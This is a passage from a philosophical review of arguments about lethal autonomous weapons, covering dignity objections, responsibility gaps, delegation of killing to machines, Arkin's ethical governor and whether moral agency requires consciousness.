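He rejects the usual view that a weapon is evil because nobody can use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality. An army can use even anti-personnel mines that way if it lays them around a base, in a marked field with a fence that keeps civilians out. And if evil weapons were wrong only because they broke those two rules, nobody would need a separate category for them. He finds the argument that they cause too much suffering more persuasive, but thinks it also fails once people are honest about what accepted weapons do.

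Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced by Sparrow's view that autonomous weapons are evil because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and make war more horrible. They answer that starvation, poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, and that autonomous weapons need not. But this assumes that gratuitous suffering explains why those methods are evil, which Sparrow has just questioned. He has a point, since a soldier with an ordinary shell fragment in his stomach may suffer as much as a man who has breathed gas. Their answer also leaves out one of Sparrow's better examples, mutilating a corpse, which is a war crime even though it hurts nobody. So soldiers can do something evil in itself to their enemies without being cruel to them, though this doesn't yet show that sending a robot is an example.

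Sparrow relies on convention for that. Societies disagree about what counts as mutilating a body, but they agree much more widely that enemies' bodies deserve respect. A soldier who knows the local understanding and flouts it shows contempt. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone has a similar meaning at present. His evidence is the public's revulsion, for which he cites survey data, and he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. On this view, whether the robot or the officer does the killing no longer matters, because the officer shows disrespect by using the robot.

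This answer to the comparison with older weapons is better than it first appears. Jenkins and Purves asked for a deep moral difference between the robot and the cruise missile, but a convention doesn't require one. A raised middle finger is insulting and a raised thumb isn't, only because convention gives them different meanings.

But conventions usually give people only weak reasons. Suppose the enemy's religion forbids washing the dead. Medics should leave enemy bodies unwashed if nothing else is at stake, even if they think the rule is superstitious. If the bodies are spreading disease through a camp full of prisoners, the medics should clearly wash them. Some conventions may not give even a weak reason. If enemy soldiers thought it degrading to be killed by a woman, no army would owe it to them to keep its women at home. Skerker and colleagues likewise say that survey data about robots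 need critical scrutiny before anyone treats them as decisive.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a way of ranking these reasons. It describes an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. Her only available troops will probably attack civilians, whereas her machines could tell civilians from fighters very accurately. The article holds that she should send the machines even if doing so would express contempt for the soldiers defending the position. Protecting civilians is a matter of what it calls basic dignity, which concerns people's ability to run their own lives, and contempt by itself doesn't take that ability away from anyone. The article admits to asserting the priority of basic dignity "rather dogmatically", and one could object that this priority makes the mutilation of corpses a lesser matter too. But perhaps it is a lesser matter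 than the deaths of civilians, since an officer who could save a village only by letting someone mutilate a corpse ought to save the village.

Sparrow might reply that he is defending a treaty, and that a treaty needn't give the right result in every battle to be worth having. He points out that people argued over chemical weapons for a long time before the world agreed to prohibit them. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise strengthen the revulsion that justified it. However, the same argument could be made for banning any weapon that people could learn to hate, and a treaty that led to many civilian deaths would need a better justification.

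### The dignity objection

Lawyers and campaigners more often say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey 2018) summarises an influential version of this argument, which the philosopher Peter Asaro gave in 2012. Asaro argues that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation. For instance, under Red Cross guidelines, soldiers deciding whether they may attack a civilian who has joined in the fighting have to consider whether his actions do enough harm, whether they cause it directly, and whether he means them to help one side against the other. Asaro infers that the law presupposes human combatants who consider the evidence and reach a judgement, and that it is wrong to take a life without such a judgement. He therefore takes respect to be something like due process, and thinks that whoever provides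 it must be human, or at least able to act as a human judge would.

Due process is an awkward model for war, because a sniper doesn't give a sentry a hearing. At most, the sniper makes a judgement about that particular sentry, which a mine-layer doesn't do.

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, objects that people attacked by a machine cannot appeal, even in vain, to their enemy's humanity (quoted in Renic and Schwarz 2023, *Crimes of Dispassion*). But the sentry cannot appeal to anyone when attacked by the missile or the mine either. In fact, he can surrender to the machine, which by stipulation will hold its fire, but he cannot surrender to a mine. Heyns also holds that a person must consider each particular case and approve the use of force. This does separate the missile from the machine, because the submarine officer can approve one strike at one place, while the machine's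 commander can approve only a general plan. But the mine fails this requirement too, as does any other trap.

The law of war permits soldiers to shoot enemy soldiers but doesn't require them to. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* warns that a machine may turn this permission into an instruction, and links dignity to a soldier's choice to hold back. On this account, dignity requires a human who could have spared the sentry. The missile and the mine spare nobody, while an autonomous weapon might copy a good soldier's mercy. But one good soldier might spare the sentry where another would shoot, so somebody would have to decide in advance which of them the weapon should copy.

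Others base the dignity objection on Kant's principle that nobody should treat human beings as mere objects, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes. But being treated as an object doesn't seem to depend on whether a machine is involved. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, recalls that Germany's constitutional court refused to let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, even to save people on the ground, because that would use the passengers as a means of protecting others. This would be true even if the minister who gave the order deeply regretted it.

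Critics also say that the machine reduces its victim to data. A points formula that ranks patients for a scarce kidney does the same, and some patients might well prefer it to a doctor who has favourites. Killing someone is different from giving a kidney to somebody else, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that people can use data to decide about someone without insulting him.

Renic and Schwarz give the most developed answer to the comparison with older methods of killing, because they largely accept it. They place autonomous weapons in a history of what they call systematic killing, in which officials sort people into fixed categories and kill them dispassionately. During the Vietnam War, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and troops came to treat almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. In the American drone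 programme, according to an intelligence source they quote, analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons make this kind of killing worse. In their view, the offence to dignity lies in the process that chooses the target, so it doesn't matter that a drone and an autonomous weapon may carry the same missile.

Many of Renic and Schwarz's worries are about wrong classifications, such as a system detecting a pattern where there is none, and a perfect machine that never misclassified anyone would avoid these. They would probably have little patience for this hypothetical, because they think philosophers in this debate rely too much on abstract possibilities. But they also claim that people should not be at the mercy of systems that lack "the capacity to properly assess and weigh their moral worth", which would include even the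 perfect machine. They concede that human armies constantly fail to weigh people's worth, but they object that the machine couldn't weigh it even in principle. This view is very close to that of Skerker and colleagues, and it requires something like a duty-bearer. Renic and Schwarz's own history is a difficulty for it, because the men who counted bodies in Vietnam had the capacity to weigh moral worth, and this did little to protect the villagers.

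Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but doubts that the case for it should rest on dignity. She concludes that these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, that other weapons and technologies do so too, and that the word "dignity" is ambiguous. She also lists other critics of the dignity argument, including the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. If dignity concerns how people die, it may even favour autonomous weapons. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and without medical care, and asks whether a weapon that killed instantly might be an improvement.

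### Does the killer have to be conscious?

Haiden thinks that critics such as Heyns, who complain that the machine is mindless, have misidentified what bothers them. He imagines a machine that reasons carefully about how to protect human life, risks its own destruction to avoid killing anyone, and never acts out of fear or revenge. It would take more account of people's lives than an exhausted soldier does. If it would still be wrong to let this machine kill, the reason must be that it lacks consciousness, meaning that it has no subjective experience. It cannot appreciate that the sentry has a point of view of his own, and it doesn't have to live with its decision.

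Haiden takes his account of respect from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. A customer who is rude to a waiter treats him as a minor character in the customer's own story, and on reflection the customer should realise that the waiter has a story too. Respecting other people means recognising this about them and letting it limit what one does to them. Only a conscious being could recognise it in Haiden's sense.

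The sentry's consciousness helps to explain why his life matters, but it doesn't follow that only a conscious being may kill him. That requires a further argument. Haiden thinks the most promising one is that people undermine norms they care about when they send non-conscious agents to kill conscious ones, but he concludes that even this doesn't show that such killing necessarily violates anyone's dignity. He thinks people first have to settle how they can express respect for conscious life. On this view, the dignity objection again depends largely on the conventions Sparrow describes.

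Haiden's version also requires less than a duty-bearer, as the sociopathic soldier shows. He is conscious and may know that the sentry's life matters to the sentry, but it doesn't matter to him. Skerker and colleagues say that nobody can cede a right to such a man. But Haiden thinks people are troubled by the absence of a conscious killer, and this soldier seems to be one. He also makes the human decision that Asaro and Heyns ask for, and the sentry could plead with him, though it would do no good. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* holds that an attacker, human or not, shows basic respect by acting as a responsible soldier would. The sociopath and the machine both meet that standard if they keep to the rules, as would a pack of dogs trained well enough to do the same.

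## The officer who launches the weapon: who wrongs the victim

An officer sends an autonomous weapon into an enemy-held wood with instructions to attack soldiers there until noon. It finds three sentries beside a path and shoots the one in the middle. If the martial contract is right, all three had given the officer permission to attack them, and it is natural to say that she has used that permission, though with an unusual weapon. Skerker and colleagues deny this because they think the "intermediate status" of the machine's agency means she cannot count as targeting the man it shot. Their argument depends on this claim, because if she did target him, it doesn't matter that he could never have ceded a right to the machine.

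### A tool or an agent

An anonymous referee argued to Skerker and colleagues that their objection fails whether or not the weapon is sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war. If it isn't, it is a tool, and the officer kills with it as she would with a rifle, without handing the task to anyone. If it is, it can apply the rule of proportionality, which seems to require an appreciation of what lives are worth. In that case it may well be a moral agent, and enemy soldiers can cede their rights to it just as they do to the officer.

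Skerker and colleagues accept the referee's point about simple weapons. But they use their distinction between three kinds of mistake to argue that a sophisticated machine that made few empirical and practical mistakes could follow the rules well without being a moral agent. They conclude that such a machine could target people itself, and that an officer who sends it is "outsourcing the task of harming".

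Skerker and colleagues are right that good conduct doesn't prove moral agency. But a behaviourally equivalent machine also gets the moral questions right, and avoiding empirical and practical mistakes can't explain how. They would also have to claim that a machine can reach the right moral verdicts without appreciating the reasons for them, which may be true.

The larger problem is that Skerker and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow. If the machine isn't a moral agent, the referee can reply that it must be a tool, and a very good one. For their conclusion to hold, the machine must have some feature that stops the attack from being the officer's, and it is hard to say what that feature could be.

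An officer can attack a sentry even if the machine settles which sentry dies. An officer who sets off an avalanche above an enemy column doesn't know which men the snow will bury, but she has clearly attacked them. Unlike snow, the machine perceives its surroundings and responds to them, but so does a dog. If a security guard sends her dog into a dark warehouse after an intruder, the dog finds the man, chases him and picks a leg to bite. The guard has still set her dog on him, and his complaint is against her. A dog has desires and fears, so it is probably more of an agent than any weapon now in use.

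A go-between seems to take over an act from the sender only if the go-between can answer for it. In criminal law, a man who gets a five-year-old to put poison in someone's tea counts as the poisoner, because the child can't answer for it. If he hires a competent adult instead, the adult is the poisoner and he is an accomplice. A machine that is nearly a moral agent, as a small child is, can't answer for what it does either, which suggests that its killings belong to the officer more fully than a human subordinate's would.

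Skerker and colleagues could give up the claim that the officer doesn't target the sentry, and say instead that she targets him in a way he never agreed to. This would be a better position, since people can break the terms of a permission while acting entirely by themselves. But the argument would then no longer rely on the machine's peculiar status. It would depend on whether soldiers have agreed to attacks by weapons that select their targets, and we can't settle that by appealing to the machine's agency.

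### Robillard and the retired engineer

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the middle category because he thinks it is incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. On his view, an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a human institution in physical form. An office can illustrate the second option. Its clerks read reports from the front and follow a manual that tells them whom to attack. The manual may sometimes produce an order that nobody expected, but the people are the only decision-makers in the building. Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that it makes no moral difference whether a set of procedures runs on a computer or in "an office building full of workers".

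Robillard thinks that if the weapon did make its own decisions, it would be responsible for them in proportion to its autonomy. It might also have rights and interests, and people could then seriously wrong it by reprogramming it, switching it off or making it fight their wars. He rejects only the idea of a "weird moral chimera", a weapon that makes its own decisions when neither it nor anyone else is responsible for them.

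He may be wrong to call this incoherent, since dogs and toddlers seem to make decisions, in some modest sense, and nobody holds them responsible. But his conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. The guard is responsible for what her dog does in the warehouse even if the dog decided which leg to bite.

In a note replying to Robillard, Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers have no reciprocal moral relationship with the people who design weapons. If designers were parties to the martial contract, they too would have ceded their right not to be attacked. An elderly engineer who helped design an aircraft thirty years ago would then be a legitimate target for soldiers whom that aircraft now threatens, which is hard to believe. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether a learning machine could make genuine decisions, which they say would take a complicated technical and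 philosophical discussion to settle.

This shows that designing a weapon doesn't make someone a party to the contract, but Robillard doesn't need designers to be parties. He claims that they can be responsible for deaths, and someone can be responsible for a death without being open to attack. For example, a carmaker may be responsible for a fatal crash, but that doesn't permit the victim's family to attack its retired employees.

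Skerker and colleagues also concede that soldiers have their relationship with "the agents who decide to use those weapon systems". In the wood, that agent is the officer. If the sentry's relationship is with her, it already has a duty-bearer at each end, and the machine doesn't need to be one. Skerker and colleagues could add that the relationship breaks down when the weapon selects the target itself, but that is the claim Robillard disputes.

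### The plan and the shot

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, thinks the officer or programmer makes the decision to kill, but he still sees something bad in leaving the rest to a machine. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that people have made. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus distinguishes the programmer's macro-choice, to attack enemy soldiers in a certain area, from the machine's micro-choice, to shoot the middle sentry rather than the other two. It may be impossible to find out why the machine chose that sentry.

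He doesn't think the micro-choice violates the sentry's dignity, because it is often just as arbitrary which of three men dies when a mortar crew fires at them.

Simpson and Müller's conjecture fits this picture: responsibility depends on whether a system can decide on its own ends. A weapon's calculations may amount to weighing reasons, but if its programmers have fixed its ends and it can't revise them, they keep enough influence over its behaviour to be responsible for it. The machine in the wood chose a sentry as its target but didn't choose to be at war with him. Few officers would want to launch a weapon that could drop its mission and take up another, but there would be a stronger case for treating that weapon's choice as intervening between the officer and her victim.

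Leveringhaus's Argument from Human Agency is about a different loss. Soldiers have often declined to fire at the enemy, even under orders. A machine that has picked its target will carry out its programming, so once an army sends it, no one can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus claims that an army that removes people from the moment of killing removes the chance to act on pity or mercy, but he doesn't claim that this wrongs the sentry. He concludes that the humanitarian gains from such weapons must be high to justify them, and accepts that saving enough lives could do so.

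The argument raises the question of how long a decision has to remain open. A mortar crew can't call a shell back either, but a shell lands within a minute, while the weapon in the wood keeps going until noon. By ten o'clock the officer may have heard that the war is nearly over, or seen the sentries kicking a ball about, and wish she had never sent it. A radio link that let her recall the weapon would address much of this worry. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, similarly argues for prohibiting weapons that operate without human supervision, but allows that some supervised weapons may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. A recall link wouldn't satisfy Skerker and colleagues, though, because the machine would still have picked the sentry.

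Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, quotes her answer to the worry that machines can't handle moral complexity: a "conscientious human commanding officer" need only send them where they can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. For example, if no civilian has entered a wood for months and everyone in it wears a uniform, a machine that can recognise uniforms and surrender may be good enough. The officer has then done the difficult moral thinking before the launch. She has also made sure that the machine never has to decide how many civilians a target is worth, the decision Skerker and colleagues seem most anxious to keep from it.

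Even Burri thinks something is missing when the machine shoots. She holds that, where the risk to a soldier on the just side is very small, the morally best way to kill an unjust enemy is for that soldier to feel the weight of the decision and act with empathy, for the right reasons. She still thinks it reasonable to send a machine to remove that small risk. Arandjelović objects that she has conceded too much, because killing often leaves soldiers with lasting psychological damage, and letting the machine do it would be more compassionate if the outcome is the same. Both are comparing better and worse ways to carry out a permissible killing, so the sentry could be killed in a less than ideal way without anyone having wronged him.

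### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow first argued against these weapons on the ground that nobody might be responsible for what they do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. In his example, an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial. His argument, slightly compressed, runs as follows:

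1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths we cause.
2. We can't justly hold the designers responsible, because they built the machine to learn and to act in ways they couldn't predict.
3. We can't justly hold the commanding officer responsible either, because she no more controls the machine than she controls a subordinate who disobeys her.
4. We can't hold the machine responsible, because punishing it would make no sense unless it could suffer.
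5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

A machine that could suffer and understand its punishment might close the responsibility gap. But such a machine would probably be a full moral agent, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of a soldier.

As Jenkins and Purves pointed out, the argument is much weaker if the machine never commits a war crime. Sparrow could answer that his first premise covers all deaths in war, including lawful ones. But if the machine is perfect, there seems to be no responsibility gap for lawful deaths either. The officer in the wood can say that she sent it to attack enemy soldiers and that it attacked one. She couldn't have predicted which one, but that sort of ignorance rarely excuses anyone. Arandjelović compares this excuse to that of a gunman who says he couldn't foresee the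 consequences of shooting someone in the head because he didn't know exactly which parts of the brain the bullet would damage.

For machines that do make mistakes, Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow with the case of child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda, abducted children and armed them. The children may not have been fully responsible for the killings they carried out, but Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility, because the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible. They say the same of someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone. The learner can nearly drive, but that doesn't excuse the person who let him.

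They do think engineered systems create a smaller gap. Engineers might justifiably build a bridge to survive any flood likely to happen more than once in 300 years, because a stronger one would use money that could do more good elsewhere. If a worse flood then sweeps the bridge away, nobody is to blame for the deaths. An autonomous weapon might likewise meet every reasonable standard and still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred soldiers. Those civilians had a right not to be attacked, yet there might be nobody to blame for their deaths.

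Simpson and Müller think that whether people may accept a weapon like that depends on whether it distributes risk fairly. They imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only Toads drive, while Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers bear all of the danger and get none of the benefit, so a Toad is usually to blame when a pedestrian dies. Unlike these cars, robots that made the enemy's civilians safer, as in the caretaker's district, would benefit the people they endangered. Simpson and Müller admit that sharing the same total risk equally would be fairer, but a robot can't pass part of a civilian's risk back to the soldier who stayed at home. They think it would be perverse to refuse a weapon that makes some people safer just because it makes others even safer.

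A state can also make amends without finding a culprit in its chain of command. Leveringhaus cites Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the people affected even though he had acted on his own. Compensation isn't the same as a trial, but this case shows that victims can have a claim on a state whose commanders ordered nothing wrong.

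Skerker and colleagues say that their account rescues part of Sparrow's argument. They reason that if nobody can be held accountable for a soldier's death, then whatever killed him was not a duty-bearer, and so he never ceded it his right. But they also say that a wounded soldier "can rationally resent the enemy officer" who sent the machine. If he can, somebody can be held accountable every time an army sends such a weapon, and the accountability gap Sparrow describes does not exist. Their objection would then be that the officer is guilty, whereas Sparrow's was that nobody can be held accountable. It also puts her in an odd position, because she is involved enough in the killing to be blamed for it but not enough to have used her permission to kill.

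### The falling boulder

If the officer is too far away for the machine's attack to be hers, it is difficult to say that anyone has violated the victim's right not to be attacked, because on McMahan's view a machine without duties can't violate a right, just as a falling boulder can't.

Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, calls this problem Agency Without Duties. In adult human beings, the ability to act independently normally comes with duties to respect other people's rights. Autonomous systems seem to have something like the independence without the duties. If violating a right means breaching a duty, how can such a system's victims have had their rights violated? Eggert accepts that the people who designed or launched the system will often have violated them, but thinks there may be cases in which nobody can trace the harm to a breach of duty by any human. This could happen if everyone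 involved built, tested and launched a weapon with proper care, and it then killed a shepherd for a reason nobody could have foreseen.

One response is that the shepherd was unlucky, like someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this inadequate. A reckless driver who runs over a woman wrongs her, whereas a woman run over by a trolley that the wind set moving is unlucky. Someone killed by an autonomous vehicle doesn't seem to fit either description. Eggert worries that calling such a death bad luck gives too little weight to the victim's rights, since people normally have a claim to compensation when their rights are violated, but not when lightning strikes them.

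She is right that the shepherd's family should get something, but they could have a claim to compensation even if nobody violated his rights. Simpson and Müller discuss a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate. The company may be justified in selling the drug and still owe those patients compensation. Eggert herself says that people can owe compensation for harm without being morally responsible for it, for instance because they have benefited from an injustice. Unlike the wind, an army that chose to risk the shepherd's life can surely owe his family compensation.

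Another response comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held in *The Realm of Rights* that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This helps to explain why people may defend themselves against threats that are nobody's fault, such as a man whom a gust of wind has blown off a cliff towards them. On this view, the machine itself could violate the shepherd's right, and his family's claim would rest on firmer ground. McMahan's boulder is an objection to exactly this view. Eggert finds the view oddly appealing for machines, but in the end she can't see how to reconcile it with the idea that only responsible agents are under moral constraints. It would apparently take a new category of agent, one that can breach duties without being able to fulfil them. (She also considers, and rejects, building machines to act as though they had duties.)

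None of this is much of a problem for the officer in the wood. A man who levers a boulder off a cliff onto a campsite wrongs the campers, even though the boulder has no duties. The sentry's death is similar. The officer sent the machine to attack people like him, and it did, so she wronged him unless she had his permission, in which case nobody did. Agency Without Duties gets its force from deaths that nobody is answerable for, such as the accidental killing of a shepherd, but a machine that never errs doesn't cause such deaths.

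Eggert wonders whether "autonomising" a harm could be a third kind of conduct, alongside doing harm and allowing it, and Skerker and colleagues might welcome this suggestion. The officer would then neither have killed the sentry nor merely have let him die, which would give some content to her intermediate position. But she was permitted to kill him, and presumably also to let him die, so it would be surprising if something between the two were forbidden.

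### What a machine may do that a soldier may not

Delegation may also seem to make wrong acts permissible. In Eggert's example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think that pushing him would be wrong, and part of the wrong may be that the person who pushes him uses him as a means. A robot doesn't use anyone in this sense. If that part of the wrong disappears, perhaps a robot may push him, and then it is hard to see why it would be wrong to put the robot there. Eggert calls this the Problem of Perverting Permissibility. She suggests avoiding it by focusing on the victim's rights, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians.

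The loophole is limited because somebody has to program the robot. An engineer who builds a machine to push people off bridges is planning to use them as a means, and she is to blame even if she is absent when it happens. But this reply depends on the premise that if it would be wrong to do something oneself, it is also wrong to program a machine to do it. Francis and Karhu argue that this isn't always true.

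They reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which says that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. Programming a machine, they think, is more like acquiring a disposition than performing an act. Suppose a police force replaces its hostage negotiators with robots and announces that the robots will respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, killing the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If this is certain to stop anyone from taking hostages, it may be permissible to program the robots that way, even though it would be wrong for an officer facing a real kidnapping to order the same attack.

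Their other main example does not depend on deterrence. Three unconscious patients, with blood types A, B and AB, have a disease that will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, killing the patient who would have lived and saving the two who would have died. Once doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing a particular healthy person to save two others, and most people think that is wrong. In a second version, someone has to program a medical robot before the form is known. Programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so each would have reason to want this. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming the robot this way is permissible.

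The philosopher Johann Frick would object that a procedure is acceptable only if every stage is justifiable to each person at the time, including stages that a machine carries out. When the robot gives the drug, nobody could justify this to the patient who is about to die. Francis and Karhu answer that a machine's behaviour can't be justified or unjustified. People have to justify programming the robot and deploying it, and after that "no further question of justification arises". If they are right, the sentry in the wood can ask the officer to justify sending the weapon, but the machine makes no second decision that must also be justified to him.

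Francis and Karhu's argument has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone who wants a human supervisor. Once the disease has taken its final form, a doctor in the room apparently ought to stop the robot, which makes programming it pointless. Their main answer is to limit their claim to cases where nobody can override the programming. So programming a machine to do some things might be permissible only if people can't change their minds later, whereas Leveringhaus objects to autonomous weapons because they prevent people from changing their minds.

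This counts against behavioural equivalence as a standard for how a weapon should behave. If Francis and Karhu are right, it may sometimes be permissible to build a machine that does what no good person would do on the spot. They add in a note that it can also be wrong to program a machine to do something a human would be permitted to do.

Suppose a sniper in a farmhouse has pinned down a soldier, who can save his own life only by throwing a grenade that will probably also kill the farmer. Many people think he may throw it. If the sniper has pinned down a machine instead, the army stands to lose only equipment, and killing the farmer to save it would be outrageous. Yet a machine that copied the soldier exactly would do so. Eggert makes the related point that self-driving cars perhaps shouldn't favour their passengers as much as the passengers could favour themselves. She also argues that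 the rules for weapons must be stricter than those for soldiers because fear and confusion can excuse a soldier but not a machine. That argument is weaker, because the standard for a good soldier already forbids acts that fear might excuse.

Skerker and colleagues could repair the comparison by imagining a conscientious person who operates the weapon by remote control. Her own life is not at risk in the farmhouse, and she would let the machine be destroyed rather than kill the farmer. She is a better model for a weapon than the soldier on the ground, but someone still has to choose that model. If an army instead builds its weapons to copy the pinned-down soldier, the farmer's family will have a complaint against the people who judged his example good enough, even if the weapons follow it perfectly.

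## The machine built to act as if it had duties

An army that wanted a weapon to behave like a conscientious soldier would have to build the good conduct in. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues, with money from the US Army Research Office, described a component for doing this, which they called an ethical governor. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. Theirs sat between the software that proposed a strike and the hardware that would carry it out, and blocked any strike that broke a rule.

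The governor turned data from sensors and maps into simple statements, for example that the target was inside the permitted area or close to a hospital. It then checked these statements against a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and a list of obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. A strike could go ahead only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. Finally, the governor searched through the available weapons and aiming points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A table capped that harm. Targets at the bottom of a five-point scale of military importance justified no collateral damage, those at level two justified a low amount, and only those at level five justified a high amount. (Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.)

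In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds an aiming point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi.

Both results look reasonable, but the first has an odd explanation. A soldier who held her fire at the funeral would probably do so because the men were burying a friend. The governor had only a rule about the graveyard, so it would presumably have let the drone fire if the men had buried him in an open field. In the second simulation, whoever filled in the table had already decided that a target of this importance could justify killing the people in a taxi. Because a human set the limit and the machine only counted the passengers, this is not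 yet the machine that worries Skerker and colleagues most. Arkin told the technology journalist Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

Sparrow objects that the governor is built as if ethics were a set of clear rules with a clear ranking, when ethics is about what actions mean. Killing someone on purpose is usually murder, but not when one soldier shoots another in battle, and no list of such exceptions would capture why murder is so terrible. He thinks only a behaviourist could believe that a machine could be ethical without being a full moral agent. A behaviourist, roughly, is someone who thinks that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways.

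This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the governor would give a drone a conscience. But you don't have to be a behaviourist to want a lift that stops when someone is standing in the doorway, even though the lift doesn't understand why crushing people is bad. Sparrow has a better practical point about the suggestion that a weapon could ask a human for help whenever the ethics of an attack were uncertain. To do that, it would have to recognise hard moral questions, which may take as much judgement as answering them.

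### The moral room

Eggert considers whether a weapon could meet its supposed duties just by acting as though it had them. Her comparison goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man alone in a room, replying to messages in Chinese by following a rulebook that tells him which characters to send back. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Eggert uses Mahi Hardalupas's moral version, in which the messages describe moral problems and the rulebook supplies the decisions.

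Eggert thinks that even if this room gave perfect answers, it would not be doing its duty, because people who do their duty know what else they could have done and deliberately reject it. She calls the missing ability moral receptiveness and divides it into three parts. First, a receptive soldier perceives moral features as moral features, and so sees a woman waving a bedsheet as someone asking to be spared, not just as a moving white shape. Second, the soldier can reason about these features, which includes weighing them against each other, justifying the trade-off and handling problems that no training covered. Third, the soldier wants to get the decision right and has scruples about getting it wrong.

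A weapon that matched a good soldier in every situation would need something that functioned like her reasoning, or it would go wrong in new cases. So the weapon's critics have to base their objection on the perceiving and the caring, not the reasoning. Eggert leaves open when these matter. She suggests that people may have a strong interest in a receptive judge when a court sentences them, but none in a receptive machine for sorting the recycling. Targeting is surely closer to sentencing than to sorting recycling.

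The room also raises a problem for Skerker and colleagues. Suppose the person inside is a conscientious lieutenant who can't read the code the messages are in, and her replies determine whom the army bombs. She meets all ten conditions for being a duty-bearer. But her conscience plays no part in the replies, and the people bombed would be no worse off if a sadist replaced her. So it can't be enough that someone in the process can appreciate moral reasons. That capacity must at least be able to affect the decision. Skerker and colleagues could add this requirement with little change to their view, and they may have assumed it all along.

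### Mortality and projects

Skerker and colleagues have a more specific reason for thinking that no machine could be a duty-bearer. They argue that to understand what it means to kill a sentry, a soldier has to appreciate how much the sentry's life matters to the sentry, and that he can do this only because his own life matters to him. It matters to him partly because he has a sense of mortality. As he grows up, he comes to feel, and not merely to know, that he will die as his grandparents did. His life also matters to him because of his projects, which he chose over others, worked at, sometimes failed at, and now regards as part of who he is. He can then see that the sentry is as complicated as he is and has as much to lose. A machine could log everything it had ever done, but it "cannot fear death nor savor life", so it has nothing similar to project onto anyone else. They think this leaves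 it worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

This plausibly describes how people usually come to take each other's lives seriously, but it is less convincing as an account of what anyone *must* go through to do so. Skerker and colleagues remark that teenagers are often reckless because they think they are invincible, and many soldiers are teenagers. A devout soldier may be certain that death leads to a better life and still think it terrible to kill the sentry. A severely depressed man may see no value in his own life and still jump into a river to save a stranger.

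Skerker and colleagues could say that the depressed man must have valued his life once. But it would be strange to insist that a being that could never die, and had spent a thousand years watching people grieve for each other, couldn't understand what is lost when someone dies, provided it could feel something about what it saw. Skerker and colleagues say they doubt a machine could value its own existence partly because they doubt it could feel anything at all. So mortality probably matters less than it first seemed to, and the argument is mainly about consciousness.

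### Moral agents without consciousness

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended "mind-less morality", the view that moral agents don't need mental states. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls such views highly revisionary because they replace the usual criteria for moral agency with more inclusive ones. A sufficiently inclusive criterion might count some existing weapons as moral agents. But Skerker and colleagues ask whether the sentry could entrust a decision about his life to the machine. Learning that the machine is a moral agent in a sense that doesn't require beliefs would do little to reassure him.

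Semler is a more serious opponent because her criteria for moral agency are close to the usual ones. She holds that a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She asks whether engineers could in principle build such an agent without phenomenal consciousness, so that there would be nothing it was like to be that agent. She examines four capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that none of them needs consciousness.

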